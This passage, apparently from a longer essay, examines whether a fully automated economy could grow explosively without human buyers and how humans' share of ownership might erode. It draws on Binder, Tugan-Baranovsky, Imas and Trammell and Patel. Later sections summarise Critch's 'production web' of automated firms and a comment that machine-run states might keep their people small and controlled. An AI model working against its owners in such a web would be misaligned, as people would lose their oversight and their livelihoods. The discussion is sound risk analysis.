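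Machines could also be cheaper and wear out sooner. In an economy that doubles every year, output grows a billionfold over the life of a 30-year machine, so there is little point in making machines last that long. Some old production methods would become attractive again. A steel mill from 1947 needs many more workers than a modern one but less machinery for each ton of steel, which is an advantage when robots are cheap. Binder calculates that the growth rate American production methods would allow if labour were free has more than halved since 1947.

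With all these changes, the central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. This answers the objection that production methods won't stay fixed, since better choices could only raise the maximum rate. But the upper end is much less certain than the lower end. It depends on how flimsy machines can be and on comparisons between products made decades apart. Binder also hasn't recalculated the effect of resource depletion for the new methods.

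Averages may also hide bottlenecks. Broader industry categories don't seem to inflate the results, since going from 398 industries to 71 lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.71. Binder also finds similar rates for other advanced economies. But even the detailed tables can't show whether one specialized machine, made by a few firms, will slow down a whole industry.

Computing is such a small part of the economy that a tenfold rise in its cost would still allow fast growth. But extra spending might not speed up production of advanced chips much if the equipment takes years to develop and few people know how to make it. Binder concedes in Part 4 that chips, robots and vehicles could constrain growth more than energy does, because they need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing. They are also harder than energy to analyse from basic physics.

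### Other estimates and doubts about explosive growth

Other researchers have reached similar figures by different routes. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect AI to direct human workers at first, which they argue could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robot factories would follow, and with current technology they could reproduce themselves about once a year. Nanotechnology could then speed up growth further. The agreement on roughly one year is encouraging, but all these estimates assume that machines can do every necessary task.

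Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) includes the path to automation. *Techno Prophets Try Macroeconomics* describes it as a model in which investment in chips and research increases the computing power available for AI, which automates more tasks, while a single representative household decides how much to save. In the default scenario, world GDP grows by 23 percent in 2027. That year is about to begin and growth is nowhere near that rate, so the date looks much too early, though the size of the effect may still be informative. The GDP growth figure can't be compared directly with Binder's rates, which measure physical output. Binder avoids GDP because the prices of manufactured goods would collapse if machines made everything.

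Economists have also published much lower forecasts. Cunningham (2025) cites Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add 0.06 percent a year to growth, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's estimate that it will add 1 percent a year. Both estimates effectively assume that AI won't get any better, so they don't conflict with Binder's results. Korinek and Suh allow for full automation, and in the scenario that Cunningham reports, GDP triples in 15 years. This is growth of about 7.6 percent a year, far below the rates in the input-output model.

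The more serious disagreement is about tasks that machines can't yet do. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti, like Aghion and colleagues, treat tasks as weak links, so the tasks that improve slowly hold back growth. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports that in Jones and Tonetti's model, output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might not be detectable until after 2100.

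Binder replies that people whose jobs are automated could do the remaining tasks. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, and by then engineers would probably have automated the rest. This argument is convincing for tasks that most people can learn, such as loading awkward packages. It is weaker if the remaining task is repairing the machines that make advanced chips, because a former accountant can't learn that job in a few months.

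Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that the formula Y = AK is fragile, because if capital has an exponent even slightly below 1, returns diminish and growth eventually slows. The objection holds in the very long run but matters less for the first few doublings. With an exponent of 0.9 and a constant saving rate, for example, the growth rate halves only after capital has grown about a thousandfold. Binder's estimate also doesn't require a continuing supply of new ideas, so evidence that research is getting harder doesn't count against it.

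None of this shows whether such an expansion will happen. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. Binder partly agrees, since the calculation depends on full automation, and accepts that economists who predict slow growth may be right that full automation won't arrive. Governments could also restrict robots, although Binder doubts that every country would do so for long.

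The Foundation for American Innovation argues that if owners spent all their income on more capital, production would outstrip consumption and profits would collapse. Input-output tables can't address this objection because they show whether industries can supply one another with enough steel and electricity, not whether firms would keep investing without people to buy what they make.

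## Whether an economy can grow without human buyers

In the early 1900s, economists were arguing about whether profits would collapse if owners bought only capital. Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, an economist from the Russian Empire, answered with a thought experiment. The Bolshevik theorist Bukharin (1925) quotes it at length in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital* in order to attack it. Tugan-Baranovsky imagined that machines had replaced every worker except one, who kept them all running. The machines' owners could live in luxury, or they could consume less and use each year's coal and iron to produce more the next year, until the mines were empty. He thought they would never be left with goods they couldn't sell. He admitted that this might sound like utter nonsense but insisted that it was true.

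His argument started from tables in Karl Marx's *Capital*, which divide the economy into industries that make means of production and industries that make consumer goods. When a machine replaces a worker, the worker's family buys less food and clothing, but the factory buys the machine, along with fuel and lubricating oil. Demand shifts the same way when an owner gives up luxuries to buy equipment. In *The Accumulation of Capital*, the Marxist economist Luxemburg quotes his 1901 conclusion that total demand for goods can grow while society's consumption falls. In his view, goods go unsold only when industries expand out of proportion, for example when mines dig more coal than the furnaces can burn.

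The American economist John B. Clark made a similar argument in 1898, in his introduction to Rodbertus's *Overproduction and Crises*. He took his example from Rodbertus's friend von Kirchmann, who imagined three employers with 900 workers. Half the workers make goods for workers, and the other 450 make whatever the employers want. The employers decide never to use more luxuries than 100 workers can make, and they set the other 350 to building mills. Von Kirchmann expected the new mills to produce consumer goods that nobody would buy. Clark replied that if the employers keep to their decision, the new mills will be used to build more mills, forever. He wrote that this "presents no glut; but it is an unreal case", since rich people consume more as their incomes rise.

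### Luxemburg's and Bukharin's objections

Luxemburg complained that Tugan-Baranovsky had proved only that his sums worked on paper. She described his scheme as a circle in which the coal industry expands so that the iron industry can expand, which lets the machine industry and then the consumer industries expand, and the consumer industries feed the workers in all the others. She asked who all this was for, and called it a "merry-go-round in thin air".

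This question combines two others: who would buy the growing output, and what purpose the growth would serve. To show that some output would go unsold, Luxemburg assumed that the industries in Marx's table mechanize, spending five units on machines and materials for each unit of wages in the first year, then six, seven and eight in the following years. By the fourth year, they are short 88 units of machines and materials, and 88 units of consumer goods go unsold.

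The mismatch arises because the consumer industries keep growing as before. Luxemburg thought they had little choice, because the goods an economy has already made determine what it can make next. That is an obstacle for a few years. In Binder's model of the transition to an automated economy, breakfast cereal can't become capital, and the machinery industry needs time to grow. In the long run, though, new machines can go to whichever industries are short of them. Clark argued that manufacturers can follow any gradual change in demand, because those who keep making goods that people have stopped buying soon go out of business. His argument is weaker if automation changes demand within a few years.

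Bukharin rejected Luxemburg's claim that a purely capitalist economy could never sell its growing output, but he criticized Tugan-Baranovsky even more harshly. He regarded production as a chain that ends in things people use. Mines supply foundries, foundries supply machine shops, and machine shops supply textile mills. The market for machinery looks independent of consumption only because all the stages operate at once. Karl Kautsky, whom Luxemburg quotes, gave the example of a shirt, which hundreds of firms may help produce, including those that make the rails and steam engines that bring the cotton to port. If machinery makes up a growing share of output, the reason may be that these chains have become longer.

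Bukharin then posed a dilemma for Tugan-Baranovsky. If the coal and iron also supply textile mills and breweries, the expansion eventually floods the market with consumer goods, and the economy collapses unless people can buy them. If the coal and iron are used only to produce more coal and iron, Bukharin considered the activity as pointless as the last worker spitting at the ceiling all day.

The first half of the dilemma holds for specialized equipment such as looms, which are worthless if nobody wants cloth. But owners who want to keep expanding can order machine tools and steel mills instead, and an economy growing at its maximum rate would consist largely of such industries.

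Bukharin also accused Tugan-Baranovsky of contradicting himself. Tugan-Baranovsky accepted the theory that means of production get their value from the consumer goods they help to make. By that theory, coal that never contributes to a consumer good, such as linen or bread, should be worthless. Von Neumann's model avoids this difficulty because a machine in it can have a price just because it helps to make other machines.

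### Firms as the only customers

In the modern version of Tugan-Baranovsky's argument, every sale needs a buyer, but the buyer can be a firm. This version also adds the premises that industries can keep their outputs in the right proportions and that owners prefer additional capital to goods.

Suppose coal firms use 40 tonnes of coal and 40 tonnes of iron to produce 100 tonnes of coal a year, and iron firms use the same inputs to produce 100 tonnes of iron. Machines do all the work, and both products sell for $100 a tonne. This year each industry brings 100 tonnes to market. If each buys 50 tonnes of coal and 50 tonnes of iron, each will produce 125 tonnes next year. The firms sell every tonne, and sales grow by 25 percent a year without any human consumption.

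The firms also make a 25 percent profit, since they sell their combined output for $20,000 and the inputs cost $16,000. The $4,000 of profit equals what they spend on expansion, since they buy 40 tonnes more than they used up. When there are no workers, owners as a group earn exactly what they spend on new capital and on their own consumption. So profits needn't collapse even if owners put all their income into new capital, but they do collapse if owners spend on neither capital nor consumption.

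An economy without human buyers is von Neumann's economy with zero consumption. Sharma's *Growth Without Us* (2026) also equates an economy of machine buyers with von Neumann's. The calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that hundreds of real industries could also grow in the required proportions.

A popular variant treats AI systems as customers. In *When AIs become consumers*, Rushkoff imagines big companies competing for the business of AI agents while people no longer matter. This adds little to the argument, because an agent can spend only money that some owner or firm lets it use. If it buys computing power to do more work, the purchase is a cost of production, like the iron firm's coal.

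### Why firms might stop buying

Now suppose the coal and iron firms expect flat sales and order only enough to produce another 100 tonnes each. Orders come to 80 tonnes of coal and 80 tonnes of iron, so a fifth of each goes unsold. Sales are $16,000, the same as costs, so the profit disappears. The firms' caution was justified only because all of them shared it.

Bukharin thought such a general glut was impossible inside a closed circle of coal and iron, because too much coal could only mean too little iron. He overlooked that firms can hold on to money and buy neither. Lower prices don't necessarily help, because if coal and iron both become cheaper, a firm's expected revenue falls along with its costs.

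In his 1967 essay *The problem of effective demand with Tugan-Baranovski and Rosa Luxemburg*, the Polish economist Kalecki (1971) located the weakness in how investors behave. *SHORT note on the supermultiplier* (2020) quotes his remark that capitalists do many things as a class but "certainly do not invest as a class". According to the note, they could in principle agree to invest everything they don't consume, so that all output is sold, but they can't be expected to. *Rosa Luxemburg and Michał Kalecki* (2022) presents Luxemburg, too, as a theorist of under-investment rather than under-consumption. This reading strengthens her objection, because the missing customer may be another firm.

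The objection is weaker if one owner controls the whole supply chain. A farmer who sows her own grain needs no customers, and a company that owned both the coal and the iron industry could keep expanding without selling a tonne. A high return on machines also makes it expensive to leave money idle. But a firm that sells to other firms earns this return only if they keep buying, so productive machines encourage investment but don't guarantee it.

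The arithmetic of coal and iron therefore shows that growth without human buyers is feasible. Whether markets would sustain it depends on expectations, credit and ownership, which the arithmetic leaves out.

### The Citrini scenario

CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), a fictional investment memo dated June 2028, brought the fear that AI will destroy its own customer base to a wide audience in February 2026. It held Wall Street's attention for a week, according to Lichtenberg's *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026).

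In the story, AI replaces office workers, who then spend less. Companies that sell to them lose revenue and protect their margins by replacing more workers with AI. A former product manager who earned $180,000 a year now makes $45,000 driving for Uber. Unemployment reaches 10.2 percent, and the S&P 500 share index is 38 percent below its October 2026 peak. CitriniResearch uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy, and notes that machines spend nothing on discretionary goods. It calls the memo a scenario, not a prediction.

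Steel mills don't buy discretionary goods either, and they have long been part of the economy. Whether total spending falls depends on where the money goes. In one of the memo's examples, a company cuts its payroll from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI spending from $5 million to $20 million. Of the $30 million that employees lose, half goes to AI suppliers, and the company keeps the other half as profit if its sales hold up. If the suppliers buy chips and electricity with their share and the owners spend or invest theirs, total spending doesn't fall but moves from households to industry. CitriniResearch describes some of this shift, with profits flowing back into AI and the largest cloud companies spending $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centres while the consumer economy withers.

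The trading firm Citadel Securities replied that "Ghost GDP" violates the rules of national accounting, because measured output can't rise unless consumption, investment, government spending or net exports rise too. The term is therefore wrong, but the danger remains, because firms that can't sell their products eventually make fewer of them, which lowers GDP. Citadel Securities accepts that AI could cause a lasting contraction if labour income fell and investment, government transfers and foreign demand didn't make up for it.

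Debt could more plausibly cause a crisis. In the scenario, office workers' incomes support a $13 trillion mortgage market, and lenders begin to doubt even their safest borrowers. If banks then cut lending to everyone, investment would fall along with consumption. Such a crisis could be severe, but it wouldn't show that an economy can't grow without households, because it would result from households' incomes falling faster than their debts.

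The crisis hasn't happened so far. American consumer spending rose in the third quarter of 2026, according to Wiseman's report for the Associated Press, although CitriniResearch places most of the damage in 2027 and 2028.

### The layoff trap

If companies can see that layoffs will cost them customers, they might be expected to hold back. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, explain why they might not. In their model, N identical firms sell to the same customers. Replacing a worker who earns w with AI that costs c saves a firm s = w − c. The worker recovers a fraction q of the lost wage through a new job or benefits, and workers spend a fraction λ (lambda) of their income on the industry's products. Each replacement therefore reduces the industry's sales by

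ℓ = λ(1 − q)w.

The loss is spread evenly over all N firms, so an individual firm gains from replacing a worker if s is greater than ℓ/N, but the firms together gain only if s is greater than ℓ.

Suppose a worker earns $100 a day and an AI that can do the same job costs $60. Workers spend 80 percent of their income on the industry's products and recover a quarter of any wages they lose. Replacing a worker saves the firm $40 a day but costs the industry $60 in sales. If that loss is split equally among ten firms, the firm that replaces the worker loses $6 in sales and comes out $34 ahead. Each firm therefore automates regardless of what its rivals do, and once they all have, each is $20 a day worse off for every job it automated. Agreements to hold back wouldn't last, because each firm would gain by breaking them. A monopolist would keep its workers because it would bear the whole $60 loss.

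If some tasks are harder to automate than others, firms stop before automating every job. In one of the paper's numerical examples, AI costs 30 percent of the wage, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products and recover 30 percent of lost wages. Seven competing firms then automate 65 percent of jobs, although automating 35 percent would maximize their combined profits. More productive AI widens this gap because each firm hopes to win customers from its rivals by automating more, but the gains cancel out when every firm does the same. Falling wages make firms less eager to automate, but in the model they still automate too much whenever they automate at all.

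The result depends on what happens to the money that workers no longer receive. In the basic model, owners spend none of their profit on the industry's products, and the payments for AI leave the industry too. In the example with the $100 wage, the AI supplier gets $60 and the owner gets $40. If they spend the full $100 on things the economy produces, including machines, total spending is at least as high as before, because the worker had only $100 to spend. Tugan-Baranovsky made this argument in reply to his critics.

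Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do consider owners who spend some of their profit. When automation is all or nothing, the trap disappears if owners spend at least a share ℓ/s of that profit. In the paper's illustration, this share is half. In the $100 example it is 150 percent, which is impossible, but this calculation still leaves out what the AI supplier does with the $60.

The model gives good reason to expect restaurants or clothing shops to lay off more workers than is good for them as a group, but it doesn't establish that total demand has to fall. It covers only one industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this conservative, because in a larger economy layoffs in one industry would also reduce sales in others. But a larger model would also include the industries that make chips, robots and electricity, whose sales would rise. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the sign to look for is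 falling profits during mass layoffs, and they wrote in March 2026 that layoffs had not yet reached the necessary scale.

### When owners want nothing more

Demand can fail if owners neither consume nor invest. Imas illustrates this in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner eats 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and wants no more. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 items a day, but the owners want only 200, so they have no reason to build more machines.

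In Imas's numerical example, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they earn, and owners spend 20 cents. Automation cuts labour's share of income from 60 to 5 percent, so average spending out of an extra dollar falls from 62 cents to 23.5 cents. People also buy a basic amount whatever their income, and this rises from 38 to 40 as goods become cheaper. If firms produce only what people buy, output is 38/(1 − 0.62), or 100, before automation and 40/(1 − 0.235), or about 52, afterward. The economy shrinks by almost half even though it could produce far more than before.

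In this version, the money that owners save never returns as investment. When Imas includes investment, it has to rise from 15 percent of output to more than 50 percent to keep output at 100. He considers this unrealistic unless many more profitable investments appear. Lower interest rates could encourage investment, but if they can't fall far enough, output drops to about 37.

Full automation would create such opportunities, though, because the machines that replace workers could also build more machines, at a return of perhaps 59 percent a year. Firms that expected anything close to that would be eager to borrow even at high interest rates. The danger is greater in an intermediate stage, when AI has replaced many office workers but factories and power stations still take years of human labour to build. Wages could then fall before machines can multiply quickly, although construction workers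 would still have money to spend.

Imas concludes that AI will probably not make the economy shrink. For that to happen, labour's share of income would have to collapse, the rich would have to run out of things they want, nobody could invest in products that appeal to them, and governments would have to do nothing. He finds it hard to believe that all of this would happen at once. He still expects weak demand to slow growth, and notes that workers could suffer badly even if output keeps rising.

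Economists disagree about whether labour's share of income would collapse. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that even a mild preference for things made or done by people could keep it high, because the number of machines per person can grow while there is at most one worker per person. In the model of *We Won't be Missed*, labour's share of GDP approaches zero as computing power expands, but wages stay above zero and approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. Workers in such an economy could still buy things, though their purchases would shrink toward zero as a share of total demand.

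Imas also discusses a model in which output falls because people save too little, whereas on his island it falls because owners spend too little. In *Robots Are Us*, by Seth Benzell and colleagues, young people's savings finance the economy's machines and buildings. Durable software eventually competes with the programmers who write it, wages fall, and the young save less. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8 percent and then falls to 4.2 percent below its starting level, with a capital stock 65 percent smaller. With a much higher saving rate, the same technology leaves people permanently better off. Owners who used all their income to buy machines would avoid both the shortage of saving and the shortage of spending.

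### What the growth would be for

Growth that is feasible and profitable may still be pointless. Tugan-Baranovsky was closer to his critics on this point than they acknowledged. In a passage that Bukharin quotes, he wrote that an association of producers would aim to satisfy people's needs as fully as possible, and would never expand production without also expanding consumption. He thought only capitalism could expand production without expanding consumption. *SHORT note on the supermultiplier* explains that this is because capitalist production aims at profit, and firms can earn a profit by making means of production.

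Bukharin was right that coal produced only to get more coal does nothing for people. But firms don't need a purpose beyond profitable orders to keep producing. The coal and iron firms in the example would keep expanding as long as each expected the other to buy, even if all their owners found the result absurd.

Some owners may also expand production so that they can consume much more later, like Ramsey's savers, while others may want security or power over rivals. For the rest of the population, it matters whether the economy can still switch to producing what they need. An economy that only uses coal and iron to make more coal and iron can't feed anyone, however large it grows. Machines that can make either more machines or food could feed people at any time, but only if whoever controls them decides to switch or someone else can pay for the food. People without wages could pay only if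 they owned some of the machines or received income from those who did.

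## Who owns the machines, and whether competition rewards those who never consume

The human ownership share is the fraction of all productive wealth that belongs to people and pays them an income. It can fall even if people keep every machine they own. If they spend part of their wealth while other owners reinvest everything, both groups' wealth may grow, but people's wealth grows more slowly.

Today, the profits that a company keeps still belong to its shareholders. But a firm could have no human owners, even indirectly, if all its shares belonged to other firms that were owned only by one another. A non-profit run by software would have no owners at all, and governments might one day let AI systems hold property directly. The term "machine-run firms" below covers all of these.

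### How the human share changes

Let h be the human share and r the return, which is the same for all wealth. People spend a fraction cₕ of their wealth each year, and machine-run firms spend a fraction cₘ of theirs on anything that doesn't add to production. The average spending rate is

c = hcₕ + (1 − h)cₘ.

Human wealth grows at the rate r − cₕ and total wealth at the rate r − c. A share grows at the difference between the two, so h changes at the rate

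(r − cₕ) − (r − c) = c − cₕ.

The human share of wealth changes at a rate equal to the average fraction of wealth that all owners spend each year minus the fraction that humans spend. The return on machines cancels out, so this rate is the same whether they yield 5 percent or 59 percent a year.

If machine-run firms spend nothing, c is just hcₕ, and the share falls at the rate (1 − h)cₕ. When people own little and spend 3 percent of their wealth a year, this is nearly 3 percent, and their share halves about every 23 years. A large share falls more slowly at first, because people's spending also holds back the total. Starting from 90 percent, it takes this course:

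| Year | 0 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human share | 90% | 81% | 67% | 31% | 9% | 2% |

If people own everything, the formula predicts no change in their share, however much they spend. Machine-run firms can't gain share through thrift unless they already own something, and the formula doesn't cover how they would first acquire it.

Spending only 3 percent of wealth a year would also take more restraint than it seems to. That is 60 percent of income when the return is 5 percent, but only about 5 percent of income when the return is 59 percent. At the higher return, people who followed Ramsey's formula with a discount rate of 10 percent and an η of 1.5 would spend about 26 percent of their wealth each year, and a small share would halve about every two and a half years.

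Unequal returns can matter more than spending. Suppose people's investments earned 49 percent a year while those of machine-run firms earned 59 percent. If people also spent 3 percent of their wealth each year, their wealth would grow 13 percentage points more slowly than the firms' wealth, and a small human share would halve about every five years.

Sharma's *Growth Without Us* includes a decoupling theorem about growth that no longer depends on people. The ownership formula gives the same result if people always spend a fixed fraction of their wealth, machine-run firms spend nothing, and both earn the same return, r. Total wealth then grows at r − hcₕ, where h is the share of wealth people own and cₕ is the fraction of it they spend. If people own 10 percent and spend 3 percent of that, their consumption slows growth by only 0.3 percentage points. As h approaches zero, growth approaches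 r, the von Neumann rate, and people's spending no longer affects it. Under the formula, growth does not decouple if people spend as little as the firms do, or if taxes keep moving wealth back to them.

### What a falling share costs people

At a continuously compounded return of 59 percent a year, people who spend 3 percent of their wealth each year can raise their consumption at a rate of about 56 percent a year. After ten years they consume about 270 times as much as at the start, while a human share of wealth that began at 10 percent has fallen only to 7.6 percent.

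Ten years is also about as long as such growth could last on Earth, because Binder's solar-powered economy would run out of land after eight or nine doublings. People who spent 3 percent of their wealth would lose hardly any of their share before the boom ended. Those who spent 26 percent would see a 90 percent share fall to 39 percent, but their consumption would still rise 26-fold. Differences in saving rates alone therefore give no reason to expect people to starve.

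The share does matter for anything that machines can't multiply, such as land. Suppose firms want farmland for solar panels and bid up its rent by 59 percent a year, as fast as the economy grows. People whose income rises by 56 percent a year can then rent about 3 percent less land each year, and half as much after 23 years. They would have less and less food, even though they could buy more gadgets every year.

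The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that even a minute share of an astronomical GDP would be a fortune. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, the ecologist Pueyo (2018) replies that such a share may buy very little if the growth is mostly in digital services while food and other essentials remain scarce and other uses compete for the same resources. Biofuels have already competed with food in this way, and Pueyo cites their role in recent famines.

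The timing is less clear. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, estimate that owners of natural resources receive around 5 percent of world income, with few signs of a rise. They expect that share to approach 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world, but think it may stay low for a long time. People who already owned the right land would gain from such a rise. Montana pasture costs about $920 an acre, so the price of a median American house, $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres. Owning the house offers little protection, because most of its value comes from the building and its closeness to other people.

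A small share also means little power. An owner with 1 percent of all wealth can live in luxury as long as the owners of the other 99 percent respect that owner's property. If courts, police and armies come to depend on the larger owners, those owners may no longer respect it, and the formula can't measure that risk.

### Whether markets select for savers

Ramsey ended his 1928 paper by guessing that a society whose members discount the future at different rates would split into two classes, with the thrifty enjoying Bliss and everyone else living at subsistence. In 1980 the economist Robert Becker proved a version of this for households that earn wages and can't borrow against them. In the long-run steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages. As capital accumulates, its return falls until it equals the most patient household's discount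 rate. That return is too low to make saving worthwhile for anyone less patient.

Full automation changes this mechanism, because the return needn't fall and there may be no wages. Suppose two households both have an η of 1.5 and earn a return of 59 percent, but one has a discount rate of 3 percent and the other 10 percent. By Ramsey's rule, their consumption grows by 37 and 33 percent a year, respectively. The less patient household's wealth halves relative to the other's about every 15 years, even though both are getting richer fast. Impatient people in Becker's economy could fall back on wages, but without wages, a household that ran down its capital would have no way to rebuild it.

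Markets select for low spending, whatever the motive, rather than for patience itself. A household with a discount rate of 10 percent and an η of 1 would grow its wealth by 49 percent a year and overtake the other two, because it is more willing to consume little while it is still comparatively poor.

When returns are uncertain, survival also depends on how people invest. Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 1992 that, among investors who save at the same rate, a market tends to favour those who maximize the expected growth of the logarithm of their wealth, a strategy known as the Kelly rule. Suppose a venture either triples an investor's stake or loses all of it, with equal chances. The average gain is 50 percent, so someone who cares only about average wealth would stake everything each year. Their chance of still being solvent after ten years is only 1 in 1,024. Someone who always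 stakes half their wealth doubles it in a good year and halves it in a bad one, so they end up where they started after one of each. An investor following the Kelly rule stakes a quarter and gains 12.5 percent over the same two years.

Trammell and Patel draw the same conclusion for an automated economy. If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, and some people invest roughly by the Kelly rule, those people almost certainly end up owning nearly everything.

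None of these results requires the winner to consume nothing. If every owner is human and the thriftiest consumes 1 percent of their wealth a year, that owner's wealth grows relative to everyone else's, and they still live well. Competition pushes consumption toward zero only if some competitors consume almost nothing, as machine-run firms might.

Countries could compete in the same way. Suppose two countries start at the same size, and each could grow at 80 percent a year, compounded continuously, by reinvesting everything. One does so, while the other consumes half its output and grows at 40 percent. The first is about twice as large after two years and seven times as large after five. After ten years it is about 55 times as large, even though the second country's people are also consuming about 55 times as much as they did at the start.

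Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether the leader in AI could dominate the world through economic growth alone, without acting aggressively. If governments believe that it could, the consuming country has a strong reason to cut its consumption too. Both countries might then reinvest all their output and be no safer from each other than if both had consumed half of it.

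### Dynasties that save almost everything

Trammell and Patel apply market selection to human families. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth concentrates over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because accumulating capital lowered the return on it and raised wages, which limited inequality. Once machines can replace workers, accumulating capital no longer limits inequality in this way.

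They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is about 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. For shares in public companies it is probably above 0.9, since the richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of them and the poorer half own 1 percent. They think income inequality might settle at around 0.95 if all income came from capital and everyone had the same tax rate, saving rate and return, and suffered no shocks. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

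They don't expect it to settle even there, because saving rates and returns differ. Large investors can buy into young companies that the public can't. Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent today. Families could also use trusts to limit their heirs' spending. American foundations must pay out at least 5 percent of their assets a year, but that rule would barely slow their growth if returns were many times higher. By the ownership formula, a foundation that spends 5 percent of its wealth a year would still shrink by half about every 17 years relative to a trust that spends 1 percent.

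Trammell and Patel conclude that nearly everything would eventually belong to those who start out richest, save the most and invest by something like the Kelly rule. So the human ownership share could remain at 100 percent while most people owned almost nothing. Wealth would concentrate among countries in the same way, because poor countries have caught up mainly by making better use of underemployed workers, and they could no longer catch up that way.

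The economist Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, agrees that most estimates have found it hard for firms to replace labour with capital, and finds it plausible that robots will make it easy. The essay's other critics mostly doubt that property would survive the transition. According to a summary in Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson's reply, Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, finds it contradictory to assume that AI can do everything while property law stays the same. Thompson considers a doomsday more likely than a world of capital hoarders. He also notes that people found valuable new work after farming stopped needing them, but that point carries less weight here because farm workers moved to jobs that machines couldn't yet do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, likewise objects to the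 essay's unstated assumptions, including that the world would go on supporting human life.

In a comment below the essay, a researcher who co-wrote the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and predicts that the human share of capital will fall to roughly zero, because rapid change creates new kinds of capital and AI systems will identify the ones worth owning sooner than people do. In the formula, people would then earn a lower return than their competitors. That is a more serious threat than a spending rate of 3 percent, but nobody has measured the gap in returns, and a person with equally good AI advice might not face it.

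Trammell and Patel argue that people no longer needed for production could still demand a say if they could do enough damage. The comment replies that such threats endanger other people more than they endanger a state run on machines, and that they would give the state a reason to keep its population small and closely controlled. The reply is more convincing, because a right that rests on the ability to cause destruction gives the stronger side good reason to remove that ability.

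### Firms that keep all their earnings

Pueyo's thought experiment concerns firms instead of families, and assumes extremely advanced AI and governments that leave markets alone. A firm can grow by using its retained earnings, the profit left from its output after wages, payments to investors, wear and tear, and taxes. Firms that retain more grow faster, so competition gradually favours firms that keep these deductions low. Wages fall to the minimum that workers need, or disappear along with the workers. Firms that pay profits to households probably lose out to firms that have no effective owners or are owned by other firms. Demand then comes almost entirely from investment, which Pueyo says "would serve no purpose".

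Executives and shareholders wouldn't be safe either. Automated systems already accounted for at least half of American share trading when Pueyo wrote, so investors were becoming less necessary for deciding where money goes. Pueyo compares people who live on the profits of automated firms to parasites, which take resources from more capable organisms. Parasites mostly survive by reproducing fast, and people have no equivalent strategy.

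Pueyo is right that a firm grows faster if it pays out less. If two firms both earn 20 percent on their capital and one pays out 5 percent of its capital each year, the other will be 2.7 times as large after 20 years. But the smaller firm's shareholders have received the difference in cash. If they invest it elsewhere at the same return, they are as rich as the larger firm's shareholders. Only what people consume reduces their wealth, so paying dividends doesn't change the share that humans own.

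Firms in competitive industries have paid dividends for centuries without dying out. Many earn more profit than they can usefully reinvest, and their shareholders can replace managers who hoard it. New firms also need outside money, and investors provide it because they expect a return. Pueyo's outcome requires firms that no person has a claim on. Whether such firms can exist, and how much they can own, depends largely on company law.

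Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described a similar danger in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 post that tells several stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or machine causing it. In one, automated companies supply one another with everything they need and form a "production web" that can run without outside input. Critch argues that some processes, such as wars and economies, are "not particularly sensitive to which agents carry out which parts", a point quoted by Oregon State University's *AI alignment reading group*. In the production web, if one company slows down out of concern for people, another takes over its business.

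This story has a gap, because a fully automated company could trade with the rest of the web and produce as efficiently as any other firm while still paying its profits to human shareholders. For the web to work against its owners' interests, the companies' managers must be pursuing something other than returns for shareholders, and the owners must be unable to notice or stop them.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that nobody can be sure what today's AI agents are optimizing. They compare the problem to an employment contract that can't cover every situation. They also argue that human nature seems to keep companies from growing without limit. People communicate slowly and tend to shirk, which makes large organizations hard to run. Copies of an AI agent, however, can share what they learn almost instantly. A production web might therefore end up as a handful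 of enormous firms, and a mistake about what one of them optimizes would affect a large part of the economy.

### The race to an open frontier

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models what selection would do if there were always something new to claim. Colonists launch small craft, called seeds, toward "oases" such as stars. Whoever arrives first gets the oasis, because nobody can enforce property rights in places that nobody has reached. The arrivals build up resources and launch seeds of their own. Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary, that colonies make their own decisions and that the process goes on for a very long time.

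He then asks who will be at the leading edge. Suppose the colonists there launch enough seeds that two from each oasis survive to found new colonies. Their numbers double with each generation, so some of them can wait less or travel faster and still replace themselves. Those colonists pull ahead and become the new leading edge. This continues until nobody can go any faster without dying out. At that point, on average only one of the seeds launched from each oasis survives to found another colony, and colonists at the edge have nothing left for any other purpose.

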